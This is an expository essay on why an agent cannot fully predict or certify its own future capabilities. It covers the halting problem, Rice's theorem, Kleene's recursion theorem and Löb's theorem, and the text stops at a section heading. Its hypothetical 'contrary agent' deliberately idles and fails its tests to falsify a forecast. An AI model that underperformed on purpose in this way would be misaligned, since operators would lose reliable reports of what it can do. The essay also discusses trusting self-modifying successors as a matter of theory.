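# Limits on what an agent can know about its own future capabilities, and ways around them

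## What an agent asks about its own future capabilities

An artificial agent often has to act on forecasts of whether it can finish a task, how long the task will take, and whether a later version of itself will do better. The limits of such forecasts are a question for mathematical logic and the theory of computation. In the 1930s, Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church, Alan Turing and Stephen Kleene worked out much of what formal proof and mechanical calculation cannot do. Their results are relevant to the agent because the system making the forecast is wholly or largely the same as the system being forecast.

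Suppose a customer offers a coding agent, a program that edits software on request, the job of fixing a payroll program that crashes on certain dates. The fixed program must pass the customer's tests within eight hours. Accepting the job and failing is worse than declining it. The agent's operator may install an upgrade before the work starts, so the system that does the job may not be the one that accepted it.

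Decisions like this already arise with real systems. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested large language models, the text-predicting systems behind today's coding agents. The models forecast their own success and chose whether to take on tasks when failure carried a penalty. Every model was overconfident. Their choices were roughly rational given their own estimates, so the bad decisions came from the estimates.

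An agent, here, is a program with a memory and a budget of time, computation and tools. A task is an input together with a test that the result passes or fails. A capability is an agent's success rate on a stated set or distribution of tasks within a stated budget. For example, "passes the tests on 80% of these 200 repair jobs, with eight hours for each, a compiler and no internet access" is a capability, while "can repair payroll software" is too vague to be one. Allowing sixteen hours for each job would make it a different capability. A successor is the later version of an agent, after learning, an upgrade or a rewrite of its own code.

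Many standard models of rational action don't account for an agent's successors. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) contrast two characters. One plays a video game, can hold the whole game in his mind and never has to think about himself. The other is part of the world she acts on, smaller than that world, made of the same stuff and able to alter herself. The coding agent resembles the second character because its own files sit on a disk, like the payroll program's, and somebody can edit them.

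### Four questions of different scope

"What will I be able to do?" covers at least four questions, and the limits from logic apply to them very unequally.

1. The single task: will I succeed at this repair job?
2. The finite list: will I succeed at each of these 200 jobs, with eight hours for each?
3. The unlimited class: will I succeed at every repair job that anyone could ever submit, however long the program?
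4. The successor: will the upgraded version succeed at the one job, the list or the whole class?

The word "undecidable" causes confusion here because it has two senses, which Poonen (2012) separates in *Undecidable problems*. A single statement is undecidable in the first sense if a given set of axioms neither proves nor refutes it. A family of yes-or-no questions is undecidable in the second sense if no algorithm halts with the right answer to every question in the family. A single question can never be undecidable in the second sense, because either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" answers it correctly, even if nobody can tell which.

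That is little comfort to an agent with a customer waiting, but it does show where the difficulty of the single task lies: in evidence and time. The finite list is no different in principle. Some table of 200 answers is the right one, and the agent could fill it in by doing the jobs, which would take up to 1,600 hours one after another. (This supposes that the program and its input fix the outcome. If the agent draws random numbers, the table has to hold success rates.)

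No table can cover an unlimited class of jobs. An agent could ask for a method that gives a verdict on any job in the class, but there may be no such method. It could instead ask whether it succeeds at every job in the class. The claim that it does is a single statement, so it can be undecidable only relative to some set of axioms. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, asks how far ahead an agent's forecasts of chaotic systems stay accurate, which is a question of unlimited scope. He argues that no agent can compute this in general, but he only sketches a proof, so the paper is more useful as an example of the question than as a result.

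The question about the successor depends largely on whether the successor exists yet. If the upgrade is a finished program that the agent can read, the agent is asking one of the other three questions about a different program. If the training hasn't happened yet, the question covers every version that the training might produce. Demski and Garrabrant add that the original agent chooses which successor to build even though the successor may be far more intelligent, and that an agent able to work out the successor's every step in advance would hardly need to build it.

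### Predicting, certifying and trusting

The agent can also want different kinds of answer. Predicting means computing, before the event, what it will do or whether it will succeed. A good prediction can still turn out wrong. Certifying means establishing, with a guarantee, that the agent or its successor has some property. Trusting means acting on a conclusion, or handing work to a successor, without checking it step by step.

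These can differ even in ordinary cases. Suppose the operator runs the upgraded coding agent inside a small supervising program. After each edit, the supervisor runs the customer's tests and restores the old files if any test that used to pass now fails. From the supervisor's code alone, the present agent can certify that its successor will finish without having broken a passing test, provided that the successor cannot edit the supervisor and the tests behave the same way on every run. The present agent doesn't need to know what edits the successor will try, but it also cannot predict from this guarantee whether the payroll crash will be fixed in eight hours. Trust is involved later, when the successor reports that the repair also works on dates the tests leave out and somebody bills the customer based on that report.

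### Programs, halting and the diagonal argument

A program is a finite text of instructions. When it runs on an input, it either stops with an output, which is called halting, or runs forever. Because the texts are finite, one can number them all, and a single universal program can run any other program from its number. A class of yes-or-no questions is decidable if one program halts with the correct answer to every question in the class.

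The standard example of an undecidable class is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will halt on a given input. Poonen describes it as the request for a debugger that detects infinite loops, and Turing proved that no program can do this for all programs. If a program does halt, running it long enough will show that it halts, but no amount of waiting will show that a program never halts. An agent working on a repair with no deadline is in the same position. After a month without success, it may be an hour from the answer or it may go on forever. A fixed deadline removes this particular difficulty.

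Turing's proof is a diagonal argument, a proof that a method fails, made by building a case that consults the method about itself and does the opposite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* has a simple version with numbers. Suppose a mechanical procedure lists functions g₀, g₁, g₂ and so on, each with a program that halts on every input. Define a new function by

δ(x) = gₓ(x) + 1.

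A program can compute δ(x) by looking up function number x, applying it to x, and adding one, after which it halts. But δ is not on the list. If it were function number j, then gⱼ(j) would equal gⱼ(j) + 1, which is impossible. So the list, however it was made, leaves out a function that some always-halting program computes.

If the list contains every program, including those that run forever, the same recipe produces a program that does have a number, j. The contradiction disappears because program j never halts on input j. A list of all programs must therefore include some that fail to halt. When the same kind of argument is applied to a forecaster, the counterexample is an agent that obtains the forecast of its own action and does something else.

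### Theories and proofs

An agent that certifies needs proofs, and a proof belongs to a formal theory, which is a set of axioms with rules of inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that a machine must be able to check whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step follows a rule. A proof is then a finite sequence of statements that a machine can check.

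A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger property, and it is the one an agent wants. Suppose a program runs forever, but a sound theory is too weak to prove this. Adding the axiom "this program halts" produces a theory that is unsound but still consistent, because the axiom doesn't specify when the program halts and so contradicts nothing the theory proves about individual steps. An agent that relied on this theory could validly prove that its repair will eventually finish, even though the repair will run forever.

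Poonen gives a short argument that connects the two senses of "undecidable". Take an undecidable family of questions, and a theory whose axioms a program can list and whose theorems about the family are correct. If the theory settled every question in the family, a program could answer each one by generating proofs until it found the answer, and the family would be decidable. So the theory leaves some questions open, and there must be infinitely many of them, because a program could handle a finite number as special cases. This is true of any such theory the agent uses, though one theory may prove what another leaves open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also stresses that Gödel's theorems concern derivation inside a particular system. They do not rule out a convincing argument from outside it, which matters whenever an agent has good reason to trust something it cannot prove.

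### A program can contain its own description

Kleene showed in 1938 that a program can contain a complete description of itself without needing an endless series of descriptions of that description. Self-reference alone therefore does not explain the limits on what an agent can know about its own future capabilities. *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem* (Moschovakis, 2010) recounts that the theorem took up the last two lines of a section in a short note.

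Write any program f that expects two inputs: the text of a program, and some ordinary data x. Then there is a program z, which expects only the data, such that for every x

z(x) = f(z, x).

A programmer may write code as if its own full text were available to it, and some program behaves in just that way. The proof uses a mechanical editing operation S, where S(p, q) is the text of the two-input program p with its first input fixed as q. Let e be the program that, on inputs t and x, computes f(S(t, t), x), and let z = S(e, e). Running z on x means running e on the inputs e and x, which computes f(S(e, e), x). Since S(e, e) is z, this equals f(z, x).

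The best-known illustration is a program that prints its own code. The university course notes *Recursion Theorem* do it in English, with the instruction "Print out two copies of the following, the second one in quotes", followed by the same words in quotation marks. Whoever obeys the instruction writes out the whole thing again. In the programming language Python, one line is enough:

```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
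```

The text between the outer quotation marks is data. The command at the end inserts that data into itself at the place marked %r, adds the quotation marks, and turns the doubled percent sign into a single one. The program avoids the regress by using the same text twice, as the template and as the material inserted into it. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) compare the program's division into data and instructions with John von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine, which carries its blueprint on a tape.

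A program can do more with its own text than print it. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) describes a program that outputs 1 if its input is its own code and 0 otherwise, and Zhang and colleagues describe one that simulates itself for a limited number of steps. Imamura (2026), in *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem*, gives a practical use, in which two servers must each check a fingerprint of the other's code before they exchange confidential data. If each program contains the other's fingerprint, every insertion changes the fingerprint that the other program needs, so the corrections never end. Imamura instead built servers that reconstruct each other's source code and compute the fingerprints as they run, and concludes that "self-reference never stands in the way of implementation". However, in the trial, rebuilding the other server's complete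 software image and deriving the fingerprint took about 100 times as long as fingerprinting the source text alone.

Under a second form of the theorem, every mechanical procedure that turns programs into programs leaves the behaviour of at least one program unchanged. So no mechanical upgrade can change what every program computes, though it might make all of them faster. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) points out that the program's text may still change. If programs are numbered, a procedure that adds 1 to each program's number alters every number, yet somewhere two consecutive programs compute the same function. The logician Robert Soare, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, called the proof "a diagonal argument that fails". One tries to construct a procedure that makes every program behave differently, and the attempt instead yields a program whose behaviour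 stays the same.

A particular coding agent may still lack access to its own description. Kleene's theorem guarantees that some programs can obtain their own descriptions, but Zhang and colleagues judge that present language models have only incomplete access to themselves. Even a full description may not reveal what a program will do. For example, a ten-line program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes is easy to read, but finding out whether it ever halts would require settling Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742.

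### Ways around the limits, and their costs

An agent can work around these limits in three ways. It can ask narrower questions, accept answers that may be wrong, or get its answers from another system. Each workaround limits what the agent can ask, makes the answers less accurate, requires more computation, or relies on an unproved assumption, and usually does more than one of these.

If the coding agent considers only jobs with an eight-hour limit, it can in principle answer each question with a trial run. This excludes jobs with no time limit, and the trial run may take as much computation as the job itself. Estimating an 80% chance of success from 200 past jobs takes much less computation, but the estimate can mislead about the job at hand, and it assumes that this job resembles the old ones. An external auditor, a separate system or person that checks what the agent can do, might have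 far more computing power than the agent, but the customer then has to assume that the auditor is right.

Poonen gives an example of an assumption that cannot be proved within the system that needs it. Suppose that ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is consistent and that its theorems about whole numbers are true. Then one could in principle write down a particular polynomial equation that has no whole-number solution, although ZFC cannot prove that it has none. ZFC does prove that the equation has no solution if ZFC is consistent and its theorems about whole numbers are true. Most mathematicians would accept that condition and conclude that there is no solution, but an agent that reasons only by proof in ZFC cannot prove the condition and so cannot reach the conclusion.

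## Why no agent can answer every question about its own future

Suppose the operator adds a few lines to the coding agent's program. Before starting the payroll job, the new version asks a predictor, which may be a separate program or part of the agent, "Will this agent's repair pass the customer's tests within eight hours?" If the answer is "yes", the agent sits idle for eight hours and the tests fail. If the answer is "no", the agent does the repair, which is well within its ability, and the tests pass. Either way, the answer is wrong. We will call this version the contrary agent.

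More information would not help the predictor. It may have the agent's full source code, the customer's files and the tests, and its programmers may have told it that the agent is contrary. It can then work out that "yes" leads to failure and "no" leads to success, but it still has to send one of them, and either will be wrong.

The argument works only if the answer comes before the act, the agent receives the answer, and the agent can respond to it.

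- If the answer comes after the eight hours are over, it can be right every time. But then it is a report of the result, and an agent deciding whether to accept the job has no use for it.
- If the predictor finishes early and keeps the answer to itself, it can also be right. The agent has to do something when no answer arrives, such as starting work after a minute, and the predictor can work that out as it would for any other program.
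- If the agent cannot respond, the answer can be right even though the agent hears it. When the repair is beyond the agent's ability, "no" is correct whatever the agent does next. When its code makes it work regardless of the forecast, "yes" is correct.

Demski and Garrabrant also conclude that if someone does the opposite of whatever he is told he will do, the predictor must either be inaccurate or not share its prediction. They add that such a person is easy to control, because whoever chooses the prediction determines what he does. An operator who cares more about getting the payroll fixed than about a correct forecast should have the predictor send "no".

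A contrary agent, which tries to do the opposite of whatever is forecast, can usually falsify a "yes" by failing on purpose, but it can falsify a "no" only if it is able to do the job. It also falsifies only forecasts of what it will actually do. Suppose the correct answer to "Would the repair pass if the agent worked on it for eight hours?" is "yes". That answer stays correct after the agent hears it, as long as the forecast doesn't change how the agent works. This conditional question is often more useful to a customer choosing between agents than a question about what an agent will actually do.

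### The debate over self-prediction

Philosophers discussed the contrary agent in a debate about determinism, the view that past events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Takács traces the argument to a two-part paper from 1950, in which Karl Popper used Gödel's work to argue that no predictor can fully predict itself. According to *On the unpredictability of individual quantum measurement outcomes* (2014), Popper's predictors were "physical predicting machines", so they were part of the world they had to predict. Rummens and Cuypers credit Popper with distinguishing whether the world is determined from whether a system inside it can predict what will happen, two questions that are easy to confuse.

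MacKay (1960), in *Man as a Mechanism*, imagined a scientist who knows everything about a man's brain and writes down what it is about to do. If the description is about the man's breathing, reading it may change his breathing, but the scientist can allow for that in advance. But if the description is about the part of the brain that will take it in, whatever the scientist writes will change that part, so the description would be out of date if the man believed it. MacKay concluded that the man's choice is "logically indeterminate" for the man himself, even if the description is valid for people who keep it from him.

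This result depends on the man learning the prediction. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) points out that the scientist could seal the prediction in an envelope and open it after the man has chosen, which would show him that his choice had been known in advance.

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, tried to show that some choices can't be predicted even if the prediction is kept secret from the person choosing. His subject has at least two options, wants above all to falsify the prediction, knows what data the predictor has, and can work out everything those data imply before choosing. If the data implied that he would take a certain option, he would work that out without being told and take another, so the data would have implied something false. Accurate data therefore can't imply any prediction of his choice.

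Scriven also noted that someone with n options can falsify at most n − 1 different predictions at once. The contrary coding agent can only pass or fail, so if two predictors give it opposite answers, one of them will be right.

*Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (Lewis and Richardson, 1966), a reply to Scriven, identifies a hidden premise in this proof. The proof assumes that the predictor can do enough calculation to finish, since otherwise its failure shows only that it was too weak, and that the subject can also do enough to duplicate the predictor's work. But the amount each needs depends on how much the other does. Suppose the subject can calculate for eight hours and the predictor works by following the subject's calculation through. A predictor limited to five hours doesn't finish, while one with nine hours does, but then the subject can't duplicate its work in eight. Scriven needed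 a pair of limits at which both finish, and Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to believe that such a pair exists. They thought the conclusion that follows from assuming one was a good reason to reject the assumption.

Lewis and Richardson also considered a subject with no deadline, who can postpone his choice until he has finished calculating. If the subject can have unlimited time, so can the predictor. Neither can then finish, because if one did, the other could eventually finish too. They did not accept that an endless calculation is possible, even in principle.

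In their reply, they accepted that for every predictor, some possible subject defeats it, but they rejected the stronger claim that a single subject defeats every predictor. Scriven had compared his own result with Gödel's theorem, which shows that each system of a certain kind has its own unprovable formula, not that one formula is unprovable in every system. That comparison supports only the weaker claim, which Turing had proved for programs in the 1930s.

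### The halting problem

Suppose there were a program H that took the text of any program p and any input x, always halted, and answered correctly whether p halts on x. Use H to build a program D, which takes the text of a program p as its only input:

1. Run H on the program p with input p.
2. If the answer is "halts", run forever.
3. If the answer is "does not halt", stop.

Let d be the text of D, and run D on d. If H outputs that D halts on d, then D runs forever. If H outputs that D does not halt on d, then D stops. H is wrong either way, so no such H exists, and the halting problem is undecidable.

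D is the contrary agent, with "halts" in place of "passes the tests". Because D contains a copy of H, it receives H's answer before it acts, and nobody can withhold it. *Uncomputability and free will* (Mandayam Nayakar and Srikanth, 2012) reports that MacKay denied that his argument was connected with Turing's. The paper nevertheless writes the contrary agent as a program of this kind and concludes that a predictor that never gives a wrong answer must run forever when asked about that program. For example, a predictor that works by simulation runs D, which starts a copy of the predictor, which runs D, and so on without end. This predictor and D are Lewis and Richardson's two unlimited calculators.

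The proof builds a different D for each candidate H. No single program defeats every predictor, because for any given yes-or-no question, some predictor gives the right answer.

The difficulty also applies to agents that aren't trying to defy anyone. Suppose an agent first runs some program p on some input x, then hands in the repair only if p halts. Anyone who could predict, for every such agent, whether it will ever hand in the repair could solve the halting problem. Mandayam Nayakar and Srikanth give a similar argument, but their agent has to output 1 if p never halts, and it can't learn that p never halts by running p. An agent that only waits for p to halt avoids this mistake.

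### Rice's theorem

In 1953 H. G. Rice extended the result from halting to nearly every question about what a program computes. A program computes a partial function, which has a value for each input on which the program halts and no value for other inputs. By Rice's theorem, if some partial computable functions have a property and others lack it, no program can take the text of an arbitrary program and always answer correctly whether the function that program computes has the property.

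The proof turns a method for deciding the property into a method for deciding halting. Suppose the function that is undefined everywhere lacks the property. (If it has the property, use the opposite property.) Choose a program g whose function has it. Given any program p and input x, write a program q that, on input y, runs p on x, discards the result, and then computes g(y). If p halts on x, then q computes the same function as g and has the property. If p never halts on x, then q never halts on any input, so it lacks the property. Deciding the property for q would therefore decide whether p halts on x.

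Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, describe Rice's theorem as covering "any sufficiently complex property" and recommend it for proving limits on AI "within its assumptions". The assumptions matter more than the complexity, since even a property as simple as "outputs 7 on input 0" is undecidable. The theorem assumes that the property depends only on the function computed, and that the method must handle every program, including those that run forever.

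Capability, defined as success within a stated budget, doesn't meet the first requirement. Two programs may compute the same repairs, one in an hour and the other in a year, but only the faster one will meet an eight-hour deadline. Rice's theorem doesn't directly cover this difference. Its proof also fails for a class of agents that all stop within eight hours, because q would have to run p for as long as p takes.

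Even with time limits, some questions remain undecidable. Suppose longer jobs come with more time, and an agent starts each job of length n by running a program p for n steps. If p halts within those steps, the agent hands in a blank file; otherwise, it does the job properly. A trial run soon shows whether the agent succeeds at any particular job. But the agent succeeds at every job exactly when p never halts, so no program can determine, for every agent built this way, whether it succeeds at every job.

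A machine with limited memory has only finitely many configurations, and it will repeat itself forever if it returns to an earlier one. An observer can therefore list the configurations and find out whether the machine will stop. *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (Azadi, 2025) correctly makes this point, but then claims that every behavioural property of such machines is decidable. The claim fails for machines whose memory grows with the input. For any program p, a machine can run p for n steps on an input of length n and accept the input if p has halted, all within memory proportional to n. This machine accepts at least one input exactly when p eventually halts, so a general method for deciding whether such machines accept any input would also solve the halting problem.

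### The time hierarchy theorem

A trial run can take as long as the job itself, and the time hierarchy theorem limits how much sooner a general method can give the answer.

Suppose a predictor could take any program that stops within n² steps on inputs of length n, along with any such input, and find the program's output in far fewer than n² steps. Then one could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and input, and outputs something other than the prediction, all within n² steps. The predictor would be wrong about this program, so no such predictor can exist. The same reasoning works for other time limits. In general, slightly more time lets programs solve problems that no program can solve within the shorter limit.

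So no general method can predict a computation's result much sooner than running it would. "Much" allows for the extra time it takes to run one program inside another, and the theorem doesn't rule out modest savings. The theorem also describes how running time grows as inputs get longer, so it gives no figure for the payroll job. And it applies only to methods that must work for every program. A program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one at a time takes a million additions, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the total, 500,000,500,000, almost at once. An agent whose jobs have similar regularities may be able to predict their results quickly.

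The limit is also nearly exact. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* gives the example of a program that simulates any n²-step program in n^2.0001 steps. For an input of a million symbols, that is only about 0.14% more steps, ignoring constant factors. The same essay concludes that a predictor called Alice needs only a little more computing power than Bob to predict him. Her real difficulty would be finding out enough about Bob.

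For programs, this supports Lewis and Richardson. Whatever the predictor's limit, a contrary program with a slightly higher limit can duplicate the prediction and defy it. A predictor with an even higher limit can then run that program to the end and predict it correctly. No pair of limits allows the predictor to reach a correct answer and the program to learn that answer in time to defy it.

### Ganguly's prediction horizon

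Ganguly's claim that no agent can compute how far ahead its own forecasts stay accurate starts from a standard formula about chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. Let ε be the error in the agent's measurement of the starting state, λ the rate at which errors grow per step (the Lyapunov exponent), C a constant of the system, and δ the largest error the agent can tolerate. After t steps the error is at least Cεe^(λt). It reaches δ at the prediction horizon

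T = (1/λ) ln(δ/(Cε)).

If λ = 0.5, δ = 0.1, C = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁸, then δ/(Cε) is 10⁷, whose natural logarithm is about 16.1, and dividing by 0.5 gives a horizon of about 32 steps. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely adds ln(1000)/0.5, or about 14 steps, which extends the horizon to about 46, and another thousandfold improvement would add only about 14 more.

An agent that knows these four numbers can do this calculation about itself as easily as anyone else can. The result is an upper limit on how long the agent's forecasts can stay accurate, though flaws in its model may make them fail earlier. Ganguly's impossibility claim concerns the exact horizon, which is the largest t for which the forecast stays within δ at every step up to t, from every possible starting state. He argues that finding it would require simulating the system "to arbitrary limits", and so would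 run into the halting problem.

This doesn't follow for a single simulated environment that stores its state in a fixed number of digits, because it has finitely many starting states. The agent can try all of them for one step, then for two, and continue until a forecast misses by δ. Ganguly's own inequality guarantees a miss, so the search ends.

Allowing infinitely many starting states and a whole family of environments repairs the claim. The agent's forecasting program is fixed, and each environment has its own program p. Each starting state includes a whole number n as well as its chaotic part. At the first step, the environment runs p for n steps, and if p has halted by then, it jumps further than δ from the agent's forecast. If p ever halts, some starting state makes the first forecast fail, so the horizon is zero. Otherwise, only the chaotic part limits the horizon. A method that found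 the horizon for every such environment would therefore solve the halting problem.

In this repaired version, the impossibility comes from requiring one method to handle every environment and every starting state, not from the agent asking about itself. No other program could compute this agent's horizon in all those cases either, however much computing power it had.

Ganguly also appeals to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent theory strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. He observes that "the forecast stays accurate from every state at every time" is a claim that no counterexample exists among infinitely many cases. A theory's consistency is also a claim of this form, but so is Fermat's Last Theorem, which has been proved. The form alone therefore doesn't make a claim unprovable. To use Gödel's theorem here, Ganguly would have to show that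 proving the forecast's accuracy would also prove the consistency of the agent's reasoning, which he doesn't do. In a chaotic environment, his own formula implies that the forecast does not stay accurate forever, so the claim is false and an agent may well be able to refute it.

Even in his own wording, he says only that at least one of the infinitely many possible combinations of reasoner, predictor and internal model has a true statement of this kind that it cannot prove, so the coding agent could still have no such problem. Gödel's second theorem and Löb's related theorem do limit what an agent can prove about its own proofs, but a forecast of a chaotic system isn't a proof.

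### Majumdar's theorem on certifying general intelligence

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) applies Rice's theorem directly to capability. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a relation between an agent, a family of tasks, a probability distribution over those tasks, a scoring rule and a resource budget. An agent qualifies if it satisfies nine axioms. The breadth axiom requires the agent to have at least a set probability of reaching a set score on a randomly drawn task. Others require it to adapt within a task, benefit from earlier tasks and state its confidence accurately.

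Majumdar's Theorem 7.1 is about certifiers, programs that take an agent's description, always halt, and answer whether the agent qualifies. He assumes that some agents qualify and others don't, and concludes that no certifier is right about every agent. In the proof, he notes that qualifying depends only on an agent's behaviour and then cites Rice's theorem. As a corollary, no agent can contain a procedure that answers the question correctly for all agents, itself included.

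But Rice's theorem concerns all partial computable functions, and Majumdar's agents must stay within a budget, B. He assumes that a universal program can simulate any of them on any task "up to the resource limits encoded by B". When the budget is finite, a certifier needs little more than that simulator. Suppose the tasks are 200 repair jobs with eight hours for each, and the probabilities are ordinary fractions. The certifier runs the agent on every job. If the agent tosses a coin up to 30 times during a job, the certifier tries all 2³⁰ sequences of tosses, which is about a billion runs per job. It then adds up the probabilities and compares the total with the threshold. The other axioms can also be checked with finite sums. This would take an enormous amount of computation, but it always gives the right answer, so the theorem is false for this case.

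The theorem remains false with infinitely many tasks, provided that every task has the same budget and the agent's inputs and actions come from finite alphabets. In a fixed number of steps, an agent can read only so many symbols and take only so many actions, so only finitely many patterns of behaviour are possible. A table listing the right verdict for each pattern would be a correct certifier. Such a table exists, which is enough to refute the theorem even if nobody knows how to fill it in.

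The theorem does hold if the budget doesn't limit time. Majumdar's definitions allow episodes that never end, and if agents may run forever and the certifier must handle every program, Rice's theorem applies as he says.

A budget that grows with the size of the task is an intermediate case. No program can always tell whether agents with such budgets succeed at every task, as the agent that runs p for n steps before starting work shows. But Majumdar's breadth axiom allows a set proportion of failures. If the certifier can compute the probabilities and the scores, it can test enough tasks to estimate the agent's success rate to any precision. It can then determine whether the agent meets the breadth axiom, unless the success rate is exactly at the threshold.

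In his preliminary definitions, Majumdar also proposes that the certifier should work within the same kind of budget as the agents. Theorem 7.1 doesn't depend on this restriction, but a related result does. For any certifier, we can build a contrary agent that obtains its own description by Kleene's theorem and runs the certifier on it. The agent fails every task if the verdict is "qualifies", and behaves like some agent that does qualify if the verdict is "does not qualify". The verdict is wrong either way, as long as the agent's budget covers both the certifier's run and the work that follows. So any certifier that agents can run with enough budget left for their tasks is wrong about at least one of them. The argument doesn't apply to a certifier that takes longer than the agents' whole budget, because no agent can finish running it.

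This reading is the most relevant to real agents, which always have finite budgets. It doesn't support Majumdar's further conclusion that recursive self-improvement, in which an agent repeatedly builds better successors, is "ill-posed" if it relies on the agent to certify them. His theorem applies to certifiers that must judge every possible agent correctly. An agent choosing an upgrade needs a verdict only on the successor it is considering, and it can keep its current version if it can't reach one.

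## Why an agent cannot prove its own reasoning sound

An agent may be unable to work out which repairs a much better successor will make, even if it can read the successor's code. It can still examine how the successor decides. Suppose the successor changes a customer's files only after proving that the change is safe. If the agent could establish that whatever the successor proves is true, it could conclude that the changes will be safe without predicting what they are. Two theorems of mathematical logic limit this kind of trust in a successor's proofs, even when the successor reasons exactly as the agent does.

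### What a theory can prove about its own proofs

Let T be a consistent formal theory whose axioms a program can list and which is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. The usual example is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers and for proof by induction. Proofs can be numbered just as programs can, so T can express claims about its own proofs as claims about numbers. We write □P for the arithmetical statement that T proves P.

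T is consistent if it does not prove 0 = 1. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T cannot prove its own consistency, although it can prove weaker statements, such as that no contradiction has a proof shorter than a given length.

Soundness requires □P → P ("if T proves P, then P is true") for every statement P. T can prove some of these implications trivially. If it proves P, it also proves that P follows from anything at all, including □P. In 1955, Martin Löb showed that there are no others:

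If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) recounts that Löb was answering a question from the logician Leon Henkin about statements that assert their own provability. One odd consequence of Löb's theorem is that T cannot prove "if T proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" unless T can prove the conjecture itself.

Gödel's theorem follows from Löb's when P is 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is false, the implication □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent to the consistency of T. If T proved that implication, it would also prove 0 = 1.

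### The proof of Löb's theorem

The proof relies on three facts about □, which logicians call the derivability conditions.

- **Necessitation:** if T proves P, then T proves □P. Checking a proof is a finite calculation, and T can carry it out.
- **Distribution:** T proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q). A proof of P → Q and a proof of P together make a proof of Q.
- **Internal necessitation:** T proves □P → □□P. In other words, T can prove that its own proofs are checkable.

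It also needs a statement L for which T proves

L ↔ (□L → P).

L is equivalent to "if T proves L, then P". Gödel's technique for building self-referential statements can be used to construct L, much as Kleene's theorem can be used to construct programs that contain their own descriptions.

Now assume that T proves □P → P. Then T proves each of these lines:

1. L → (□L → P), which is half of the equivalence that defines L.
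2. □(L → (□L → P)), by necessitation from line 1.
3. □L → □(□L → P), by distribution from line 2.
4. □L → (□□L → □P), by distribution again.
5. □L → □□L, by internal necessitation.
6. □L → □P, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □L → P, from line 6 and the assumption that □P → P.
8. L, because line 7 is the other side of the equivalence.
9. □L, by necessitation from line 8.
10. P, from lines 7 and 9.

The first six lines hold for any P. The assumption that T proves □P → P is first used at line 7, and T proves P by line 10. The argument doesn't depend on what P is about, so a theory that proved □P → P for a false P would also prove P.

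### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff pointed out that this is a practical problem for a machine that may act only after proving some condition. Suppose the coding agent may install a change c only after proving Safe(c), the statement that c loses no payroll records. Its successor follows the same rule and uses the same theory. By reading the successor's code, the agent can prove that the successor will install c only if □Safe(c) holds. But it needs to conclude that the successor will install c only if Safe(c) is true.

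The missing step is □Safe(c) → Safe(c), meaning that if change c can be proved safe, then it is safe. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove this for a particular change only if it can already prove that the change is safe, in which case it does not need the successor's proof. If the agent could prove the step for all changes, it could prove every change safe, including one that deletes the whole payroll. An agent that reasons by proof therefore cannot in general prove that an equally strong successor's proofs can be trusted, a difficulty known as the Löbian obstacle.

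*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that builds an assistant to look for proofs. When the assistant reports that it has found one, the machine has to get the proof and check every line, even though it already knows the proof will pass. The machine has the same trouble with its own proofs. It may have a short proof that a much longer proof exists, but be unable to act because the longer proof is too long to write out.

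An easy remedy for both cases is to let the machine act on a proof of □A wherever it could act on a proof of A, but Weaver gives two others that it doesn't cover.

A machine that reasons in a theory T may prove that, for every n, T proves A(n), and still be unable to prove that A(n) holds for every n. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether some theory could always allow this step, and Weaver shows that no consistent theory of this kind can. Let A(n) be "n is not the code of a proof in T of 0 = 1". The following argument works inside T. If n is not the code of such a proof, a finite check proves A(n). If n is the code of such a proof, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). So T proves that it proves A(n) for every n. If T could then conclude that A(n) holds for every n, it would prove its own consistency, which no consistent theory of this kind can do.

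The other case is a proof of "A or □A". Either half would allow the machine to act, but it may be unable to establish which half is true, so it has to wait.

A looser rule can approve every change, including disastrous ones. Suppose we define a change as acceptable if it is safe or if T proves that it is acceptable, hoping that every chain of proofs about proofs will end in a real proof of safety. From this definition alone, T proves that if T proves a change acceptable, then the change is acceptable. By Löb's theorem, T then proves that the change is acceptable, whatever the change is.

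### Tiling and the Vingean principle

An agent design tiles if an agent of that design can approve a similar successor, which can approve a similar successor in turn, and so on without end. Approving a successor means proving that its actions will meet the agent's own standard.

Under the Vingean principle, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, an agent must trust its successor without predicting each of its actions. In a proof, the agent may therefore reason about all the changes its successor installs, but not about a specific one. Demski and Garrabrant list this kind of trust among the open problems of delegating work to a more intelligent successor.

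The supervising program that restores old files after a failed test satisfies the Vingean principle, and the Löbian obstacle doesn't affect it. The supervisor enforces the guarantee by running the tests, so the agent doesn't have to assume that the successor's proofs are true. The obstacle arises when safety depends on the successor's reasoning, as it must for any property that no test can check directly.

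### Successors with weaker theories

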